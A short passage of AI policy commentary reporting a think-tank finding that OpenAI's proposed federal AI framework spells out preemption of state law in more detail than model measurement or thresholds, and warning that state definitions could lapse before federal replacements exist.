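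OpenAI has proposed its own federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how to measure models or define thresholds. If Congress overrode state law first, the state definitions could disappear before a federal agency had written replacements.
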